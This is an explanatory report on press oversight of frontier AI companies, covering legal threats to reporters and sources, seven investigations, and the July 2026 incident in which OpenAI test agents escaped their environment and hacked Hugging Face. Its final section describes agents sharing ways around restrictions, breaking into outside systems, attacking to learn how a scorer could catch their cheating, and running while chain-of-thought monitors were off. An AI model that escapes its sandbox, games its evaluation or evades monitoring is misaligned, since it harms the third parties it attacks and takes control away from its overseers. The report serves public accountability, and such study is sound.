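# Investigative journalism as a check on frontier AI companies, and the legal threats against it

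## What is press oversight of AI companies, and what legal terms does it involve?

Press oversight of AI companies is reporting that establishes facts the companies have not disclosed, so that others can act on them. Most of it concerns frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The usual method is investigative journalism, in which reporters use documents and sources to uncover what powerful people or companies have withheld. Sources are people who give reporters information, either under their own names or anonymously. Companies can respond with defamation suits, confidentiality agreements, dismissals and subpoenas, and the law gives reporters and sources some protection against each.

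Press oversight matters because a few companies hold much of the information relevant to the safety of frontier AI. Outsiders see what a company publishes, what the law requires it to report, and what someone leaks.

### What outsiders can see without a leak

AI companies have been volunteering less information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year on how much they disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

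Reporting rules for AI companies leave a lot out. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a company has used a model, including in building other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither text specifies what information about internal use a company must disclose or make public. This gap matters because companies now use their own models to write code, generate training data and run evaluations, and a faulty model could damage its successor before any customer sees either. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and auditors.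 They concede that this may not resolve companies' worry about disclosing uses that would look bad.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does, on terms that the company helps to set. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent part of autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made. Still, readers cannot check the reasoning, which matters more when company and evaluator disagree, as they did over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from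 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Employees know what the redacted pages contain. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have weak duties to share it with governments and none with civil society. SB 53 and the European code have since strengthened the duties to governments. The signatories also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except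 the companies.

Reporters are one way around that obstacle because they have no stake in the company's products. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) argues that this structural independence lets them uncover effects that conflict with corporate goals and that a company's own researchers may not report.

### From a source to a consequence

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at an AI company tells a reporter that the company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run before releasing a model.

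At this point the reporter has a claim from one person, who may be right, mistaken or angry with a manager. To check it, the reporter asks for the test schedule or an internal message, looks for a second person who worked on the release, and compares both with the safety documents the company published. The *Code of Ethics* of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) in the United States calls on reporters to verify information before release and to use original sources where they can. It reserves anonymity for sources who may face danger or retribution and whose information reporters cannot get elsewhere. The researcher would probably meet both conditions.

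The reporter then puts the allegation to the company and gives it time to answer. This request for comment is fair to the company and a last check on accuracy, since the company may be able to show that another team ran the test under a different name. If the claim holds up, the outlet publishes the story.

A reporter cannot fine an AI company, question its executives under oath or order it to hand over its test log, so publication changes nothing at the company unless somebody with power acts on it. A regulator might open an inquiry, a legislator might demand an explanation, or a large customer might hold back a contract. Investors or the company's own staff might press for the test.

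The best available count of who investigates AI harms comes from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,060 AI incidents from a public repository that volunteers compile mainly from news articles. Someone investigated the harm in 357 of them: regulators and other government bodies in 220, media organisations in 77 and AI companies in 72. Penalties followed in 114 incidents, and government bodies imposed them in 101. The paper concludes that press investigations "rarely lead to accountability on their own", but it supports this with examples and did not measure it. Its figures also understate what reporters contribute, because many of the incidents reached the repository through news coverage. Its examples are mostly harms from products in use, such as chatbots and facial recognition, so the study is a weak guide to reporting on what happens inside a frontier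 company.

Reporting can also work without a regulator, by informing the people who buy the product. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game among users, developers, regulators and a "commentariat" of journalists and other opinion leaders. In the version where commentators can investigate developers, an investigation always reveals whether the product is safe. Users who follow the commentators' advice then adopt safe products and refuse unsafe ones, so an unsafe developer earns nothing even if the regulator does not act. A safe developer earns the benefit of adoption minus the cost of safety.

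The weak point is the incentive to investigate. In the model, an investigation costs c, and a correct recommendation brings a reputational gain b. A commentator who skips the investigation saves c but gives wrong advice with probability p, losing w in reputation for each error. The investigator's payoff is therefore b − c, and the guesser's is (1 − p)b − pw. Investigating has the higher payoff only if c is less than p(b + w), so guesses must be wrong often enough, and errors damaging enough, to justify the cost. If users ignore the advice, the investigator loses c.

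These payoffs are assumptions, and the mechanism relies on users who can refuse the product. Nobody outside a company can refuse a model that it uses only internally, so regulators, investors or staff have to act on internal risks. The inequality still shows how a legal threat can work. The model has no separate term for legal defense, but every hour an outlet spends defending a story adds to c, and a threat can stop an investigation without ever reaching a judge. The margin was already thin before any such threat. Legal scholar Lili Levi's *Countering the Mosaic of Threats to Press Functions* describes American investigative journalism as a casualty of falling revenue, with expense limiting both the number of investigations and the choice of targets.

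### Where legal threats strike

**At the source.** The researcher in the example very likely signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when she joined, a contract that forbids her to reveal confidential information. She may also have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism is true and uses no secrets. The company could invoke the NDA if she gave the reporter the test schedule, or the non-disparagement clause if she only told the reporter that its testing was careless. It might also claim that the schedule is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

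A company can also dismiss a source who works there. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. The three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement inside the company. Korbak's account involves an approved evaluator, not a reporter, so it is only indirect evidence about press sources. Whichever side is right, the firings could still discourage employees from talking to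 journalists.

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing for which the law bars an employer from retaliating against the person who made it. Whether the researcher's call to a reporter counts depends on the statute, what she reported and whom she told. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and skipping a voluntary test may not be illegal. Her employer's status also counts against her because existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and private companies build most of these models.

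*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57 to 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Only 13% had sought anonymity. Researchers learn of such cases because the whistleblower became known, so the figures probably miss many people who spoke to a reporter in confidence and were never identified.

During the checking stage, the request for comment tells the company what the story will allege. Its lawyers may reply with a pre-publication letter that disputes the claim, calls the documents confidential and warns of a lawsuit. The letter has no legal force of its own, but it can influence the story because of the cost of the suit that might follow, which a large newspaper can bear more easily than a freelancer or a small newsletter. Some letters improve the story, such as when the lawyers attach a log showing that the test took place. Others lead an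 editor to cut a true sentence, and the public cannot know how often that happens.

**After publication**, the company may sue for defamation, which is a false statement of fact, published to others, that damages a person's or company's reputation. If the company did skip the test, the story is true and the claim should fail, even if the story damages the company's reputation. If the company ran the test, it has a genuine grievance. In the United States, claimants whom the courts treat as public figures, as they might well treat a famous AI company, must also prove actual malice. This means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and has little to do with spite. A reporter who relied on the researcher and a genuine internal message would have a good defence even if the story turned out to be wrong, but one who had the log showing a completed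 test and published anyway would not. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, and Levi notes that two sitting justices, Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas, have called for the court to reconsider it.

Even a weak claim can be expensive, largely because of discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In the example, the reporter would face demands for notes and drafts, and the company for the test log. A company that did skip the test would therefore have a reason to avoid a full trial. Media defendants also fear handing over their files, which Levi lists among the reasons they settle.

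A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit brought mainly to burden or silence the speaker rather than to win. The label depends on the claimant's purpose, which is hard to prove from outside. A company that sues over a report that it skipped a test, for example, may sincerely believe that it ran one. Anti-SLAPP laws let a court dismiss such a suit early and usually make the claimant pay the defendant's costs. This is a form of fee-shifting, in which the losing side pays the winner's lawyers, and it can benefit either side. Levi cites a federal judge who ordered the golfer Patrick Reed to pay the legal fees of defendants in his failed $1 billion defamation suit, but warns that fee awards could also threaten press defendants as judges grow less sympathetic to the media.

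A company that wants to find out who spoke to a reporter can sue the unknown leaker for breaking a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and then seek a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. A subpoena can bind people who are not parties to the case, so the reporter may receive one without being sued. Shield laws let reporters refuse to reveal their sources or unpublished material, but their scope differs from place to place. The source's safety may depend on where the reporter works, or on whether the company can identify the source from its own message logs.

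### Two measures of whether reporting works

Whether the press has acted as a check on an AI company depends on whether its reporting revealed something true and important that was not otherwise known, and on whether anything changed.

A story can pass one of these tests without passing the other. Xiao and colleagues describe how the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools, which led to public outcry, a government investigation of the messaging service Telegram and a law against possessing or viewing such material. They also describe how ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, exposed an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had built for the Rikers Island jail, but the system stayed in use.

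Both tests need care. If the company in the example had been about to disclose the missing safety test in its own report, the reporter did little more than inform the public a few weeks early. If it ran the safety test a month after the story, it may have planned to do so anyway. The second test can also miss a real effect when a company runs a safety test for fear of a leak and no story appears.

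## What have press investigations of AI companies revealed?

Press investigations have revealed how AI companies treat people, whether they keep their promises about safety, and how their leaders make decisions. Of seven prominent investigations published between January 2023 and April 2026, five concern OpenAI, and the other two concern Meta and Microsoft. Because these are well-known stories and not a random sample, they show the kinds of facts reporters uncover but are poor evidence of how often companies misbehave.

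### How companies treat people

OpenAI built a filter to keep violent, hateful and sexually abusive text out of ChatGPT, and trained it on labelled examples of such text. In late 2021 it signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm whose staff in Kenya labelled the examples. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (TIME, 18 January 2023).

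Perrigo worked from hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. Under the contracts, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, at least six times what the workers took home. All four said the material had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful.

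OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had contributed to the filter, but said Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. Sama disputed the workers' account of conditions. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the figure was 70. It also said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, without saying which jobs paid that much, and that the $12.50 covered overheads as well as wages. The contracts therefore clearly existed, and the payslips support the figures on pay, but the accounts of workload and counselling rest mainly on the workers' word.

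On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook it had obtained, which set out acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots in more than 200 pages. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter, told Tech Policy Press that Meta had written it for its own staff and for the contractors who moderate and train its models. The rules permitted chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, although they barred describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information and, on request, an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters also reported, in the story that Dawn ran as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), that according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

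Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were errors that conflicted with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters sent questions. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Other passages that Reuters had raised remained, and Meta declined to share the revised version.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. The rulebook was evidence that people at Meta had written down such behaviour as acceptable. Reporters could not have established this by chatting with the bots, because the behaviour could also have been a malfunction. Horwitz and Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their Meta coverage. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and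 Engen Tham of Reuters* credits the coverage with exposing the company's willingness to subject users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, had collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, according to the Guardian text reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The reporters drew on leaked documents and on sources, some of whom were outside Microsoft.

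An earlier Microsoft review had missed this misuse. In May 2025, after earlier media reports and employee complaints, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, says in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that they missed the misuse partly because the people who knew the most disclosed the least.

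Nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's privacy commitments barred the investigators from opening the customer's files, including the recordings, so they worked from the company's own financial records, documents and messages. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in a message titled *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He announced that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of the ministry, and he thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

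### Promises about safety testing

In 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would test new models for safety before releasing them. OpenAI also created the Preparedness Framework, a protocol for measuring catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Its first big chance to apply the protocol was GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. In July the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people told the Post anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry.

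An anonymous member of the preparedness team, speaking for the company, confirmed that testing had taken a week. He said this was enough time to finish the tests, and that leaders had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. But he admitted this was "not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

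The two sides agreed on what the schedule was but disagreed about whether it was adequate. Many of the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The Post established that OpenAI had fitted a promised safeguard around a launch, but the newspaper did not show that the model was dangerous.

In April 2025 the Financial Times found that OpenAI had further cut the time for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. The Financial Times spoke to eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, by comparison, had six months.

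Two complaints concerned the content of the tests. Testers can find out how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data) and then measuring what it can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Testers had also examined "checkpoints", versions of a model that the company then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

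OpenAI answered that checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. The second point is a real defence, because a shorter test need not be weaker if software can run in two days what once took people two months. But automation does not explain why the company would skip fine-tuning on its newer models. The Financial Times had strong evidence that testers had less time, but much weaker evidence about what they missed as a result.

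### How leaders make decisions

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker saw employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The New York Times made the breach public on 4 July 2024, relying on two sources, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. Executives had told staff at a company meeting in April 2023 and had also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

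OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI about the breach, according to Fortune (2024), and they believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and denied that the memo was the reason.

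The executives' reasoning may have been sound, since a thief who reads staff messages is less of a threat than one who copies a model. But the Times revealed that a few executives could decide the matter privately, and that the public did not learn of the breach for more than a year.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a long article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave the public little detail. He returned within days. Farrow and Marantz drew on interviews and internal memos, including material that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder then on the board, had gathered before the vote. They reported that former colleagues had accused Altman of deceiving them. Altman disputes the accusation. A memo from 2023 is better evidence that a colleague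 made an accusation at the time than a recollection three years later, but it cannot establish whether the accusation was fair.

### The seven investigations compared

In the table, "none traced" means no evidence links any action by officials or the company to the story, though they may have acted for other reasons.

| Investigation | Known to regulators before? | Confirmed by the company or by documents? | Official action | Change in company practice |
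|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME on Kenyan data workers, January 2023 | No sign of it | Contracts and payslips; OpenAI confirmed the work, Sama disputed conditions | None traced | None traced; Sama had ended the work in 2022 |
| The New York Times on the OpenAI breach, July 2024 | No; OpenAI did not tell the FBI | Anonymous sources; OpenAI had told its staff and board | None traced | None traced |
| Washington Post on GPT-4o testing, July 2024 | The White House knew of the promise; no sign it knew the schedule | OpenAI confirmed the single week | Letter from five senators, prompted by other stories too | OpenAI promised more time in future |
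| Financial Times on testing time, April 2025 | No sign of it | Eight sources; OpenAI defended its methods | None traced | None traced |
| Reuters on Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | A senator had raised chatbot risks in 2023; no sign that anyone knew the rules | Meta confirmed the document | Letters from two senators | Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children |
| The Guardian and partners on Azure, August 2025 | No sign of it | Leaked documents; Microsoft confirmed elements | None traced; a rights group complained to Ireland's data protection regulator | Microsoft disabled services and tightened its reviews |
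| The New Yorker on Altman, April 2026 | The 2023 dismissal was public; the memos were not | Internal memos; Altman disputes the charge | None traced | None traced |

Companies rarely denied the central fact. Meta conceded that its rulebook was real, OpenAI acknowledged that testers had one week, and Microsoft admitted that its first review had missed something. The disputes were over whether a week was enough, whether the rules reflected real policy, and who was responsible for wages in Nairobi.

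### What reporters find and what they miss

Every story in the table relies on something a person could witness or copy without running an AI model, such as a payslip, a rulebook, a launch schedule or a memo to the board. So do Vox's 2024 reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements and The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the October 2026 dismissals. That is why reporters are good at finding broken promises, mistreatment and bad governance. In each case, someone inside or near the company knew about a decision and could describe it in plain language, and reporters could then ask the company whether the account was true.

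A flaw in a model is harder to leak, because often nobody knows about it until someone runs the right test. Such tests are expensive. OpenAI's representative told the Post that lining up human evaluators in several cities for GPT-4o had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A newsroom would have to pay for the tests, hire people who understand biological weapons, and get access to an unreleased model. OpenAI says it gives selected outside organisations early checkpoints and lets some of them test models with the safeguards removed. Ordinary customers and reporters get neither kind of access.

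Reporters can sometimes discover that a company skipped a test. The Financial Times learned that OpenAI had not fine-tuned its newer models to look for dangerous abilities, though it could not say what the test would have found. Reporters can also find flaws that appear in ordinary use, as the earlier stories about Meta's chatbots showed, because anyone can talk to a public chatbot and read its replies.

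A lack of bad press is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A company could treat its staff well, keep its promises, publish its test schedule and still release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests were too crude to detect, in which case sources would have nothing to report.

In the Microsoft case, by contrast, reporters could find misuse that the company could not. Microsoft's commitment to customer privacy kept it from looking at what the military had stored, and its first review depended on employees who did not volunteer what they knew. The Guardian's sources outside Microsoft faced neither obstacle. IPJC (2026), a religious social-justice group, published a shareholder proposal telling investors that the Guardian had identified the misuse and Microsoft's own human rights checks had not. The same gap is likely to exist wherever an AI company has promised not to read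 its customers' data.

### Which consequences came from the stories

The evidence that a story caused a change is strongest when the people who made the change cite the story as their reason. Microsoft did so when it opened the second review and again when Smith thanked the Guardian. Other reporting also played a part. The Associated Press had published its own investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products in February 2025, and its account of the September decision, carried by The New Arab, mentions both the Associated Press and the Guardian. But Microsoft's May review, which followed the Associated Press's story, cleared the company, and only the Guardian's more precise allegations led it to cut anyone off.

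Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the September findings unchanged and lists five areas of reform, including stricter reviews before national security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, as Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). A month earlier, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left along with several managers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links the departures to an investigation by Microsoft's global management into the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry, which connects them indirectly to the Guardian's reporting.

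The reporting had less effect on the surveillance itself. The Guardian reported that the military had moved the data within days of publication, and Microsoft's summary refers to press reports of a planned transfer to a competing cloud platform. The story changed what Microsoft sells and to whom, but it may have done little for the people whose calls the military had recorded.

Meta said it removed the passages on children after receiving the reporter's questions, before Reuters published its story, so the request for comment prompted the removal. The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) released his letter to Mark Zuckerberg, which cited the reports and Meta's admission. Senator Ed Markey, who had written to Meta about its chatbots in 2023, also cited the Reuters story in a new letter, and his office objected that Meta had not changed the rules until Reuters exposed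 them. The story clearly prompted both letters. However, a letter from a single senator does not compel a company to do anything, and Meta's removal of a few passages from a rulebook does not prove that its chatbots behaved differently afterwards.

It is less clear that the Washington Post's story changed OpenAI's practices. OpenAI promised more testing time in its reply to the Post, but its preparedness team said it was already rethinking the process after a stressful launch. The promise may not have lasted, because nine months later people who tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they had only days for testing. Ten days after the Post's story, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about safety and its treatment of employees, but their letter also covered the company's employment agreements, which were in the news by then.

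Sama cancelled its OpenAI contract in February 2022, eleven months before Perrigo published his investigation of the Kenyan workers, so the investigation could not have ended the contract. An earlier TIME story may have helped to end it. On 14 February 2022 the magazine reported on Sama's poorly paid content moderators for Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the firm would be winding down its OpenAI work. Four employees said their managers had given the Facebook story as a reason for the decision. Sama says it ended the work because OpenAI had asked it, in a separate pilot project, to collect images that included illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Sama's explanation and the employees' could both be true. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly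 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

Other events happened around the same time as a story but do not seem to have resulted from it. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 to help protect the company from cyberattacks, but this was a month before the Times reported the breach. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework within a week after the Financial Times story, but it would have needed longer than that to rewrite the document, and one of the changes loosened it. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

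## What did reporting add to the public account of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that works through a long task with little human help. The breach is a good test of press oversight because early reports, based on unnamed sources, can be compared with the detailed accounts that OpenAI and outside researchers published a month later. The companies disclosed the break-in themselves, but the press added facts about how OpenAI had been watching its agents, which OpenAI's first statement left out.

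### How the story came out

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught them, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and then made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system running on a model that the company could not identify.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models had driven the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI wrote only one sentence about detection, stating that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It gave no date for the discovery, so readers could not tell how quickly OpenAI had noticed.

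Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, at least a week after the trouble began. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) credits the 24 July story to Raphael Satter, Deepa Seetharaman and Kenrick Cai. Most of their sources were unnamed people familiar with the investigation, but Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the dates of the intrusion on the record. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

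Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, a span that includes activity outside Hugging Face's systems. On 28 July, OpenAI updated its statement to say the agents had also got into accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

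Reuters named one of them the same day. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal Labs, told Reuters that the agents had hacked one of Modal's customers, and he confirmed this to Axios for *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face then amended its timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). On 29 July, Forlini still listed the question of when OpenAI understood its role as open, and cited only Reuters on it.

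On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter that repeatedly quoted Reuters. Two days later OpenAI staff gave their own account at Black Hat, a security conference, and Willison (2026) set out the dates of the company's discovery in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

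### Reuters' claims against the official accounts

The table compares what Reuters reported on 24 July with OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Reuters' claim | Reuters' sources | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July | Wolf, by name | Confirmed | Confirmed that it began on 11 July |
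| OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its agent was responsible | Two people | Confirmed | Unaddressed |
| The two companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July | Wolf and three others | Contradicted in part: OpenAI made contact on 17 July | Unaddressed |
| Before the breach, an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints | Three people | Confirmed in substance | Unaddressed for the earlier notes; confirmed that agents exchanged messages in July |
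| In earlier tests, monitoring systems had turned out to be disconnected | One person | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from tests | Four people | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it | One person | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |

The last column is mostly blank because OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and its own investigation from the scope it gave METR, so the blanks are not evidence against Reuters's reporting. OpenAI's confirmations are strong evidence for that reporting, since a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it.

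The agents first got into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI connected them to the breach nine days later, on 20 July, a slightly longer delay than Reuters had reported. On 17 July, four days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report contradicts Reuters' dates only on this enquiry, though the companies did first discuss OpenAI's own involvement on 20 July.

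OpenAI's original sentence about discovering the activity "internally" was accurate but incomplete. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network, but nothing at that stage linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and contacted the company, which recognised the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement promptly, on 21 July, but left out the dates of the alert and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face, both of which it knew when it wrote the statement.

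Reuters was broadly right about the notes but got some details wrong. Its sources said an agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself. According to OpenAI, agents wrote mainly to one another, beginning on 12 May with a request for a missing file, and by late June they were sharing ways around the company's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the July breach. OpenAI linked the two in its report. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use.

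The story also referred throughout to a single rogue agent. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The claim about disconnected monitoring is the weakest of the seven. It came from one person, and Reuters' wording leaves open whether an agent or a staff member disconnected the systems. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run" on the evaluations in the incident. According to the company, the current version of those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The admission does not settle the claim either way, because not applying a monitor to a test is different from disconnecting it.

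OpenAI also did not say whether its staff had trouble keeping up with test data. The three outside analysts did have trouble with the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts they were given. METR reported that the volume forced them to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their difficulty makes the claim about OpenAI's staff plausible, but the analysts had only six days, and OpenAI's staff had more time and better tools.

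It is still unclear which inaccuracies the spokeswoman had in mind. She may have meant the number of agents, the date of first contact, or the day the escape began, which Reuters put at around 9 July and OpenAI at 8 July. OpenAI's later publications did not contradict the story's central claim about the delay. When a company calls a story inaccurate without naming an error, readers cannot check the objection. In this case, most of the details they could eventually check supported the reporters.

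OpenAI's statement of 21 July mistakenly said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test, and news coverage and the attorneys general repeated the error. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might catch them cheating. The reporters' unnamed sources proved more reliable about the delay than OpenAI's statement was about the motive, although OpenAI had called its findings preliminary.

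### What the reporters did not find

OpenAI's report was more damaging than Reuters' story in one respect. Reuters had reported "indications of strange behaviour" before the breach, but OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had seen such behaviour three times and that the tests had continued.

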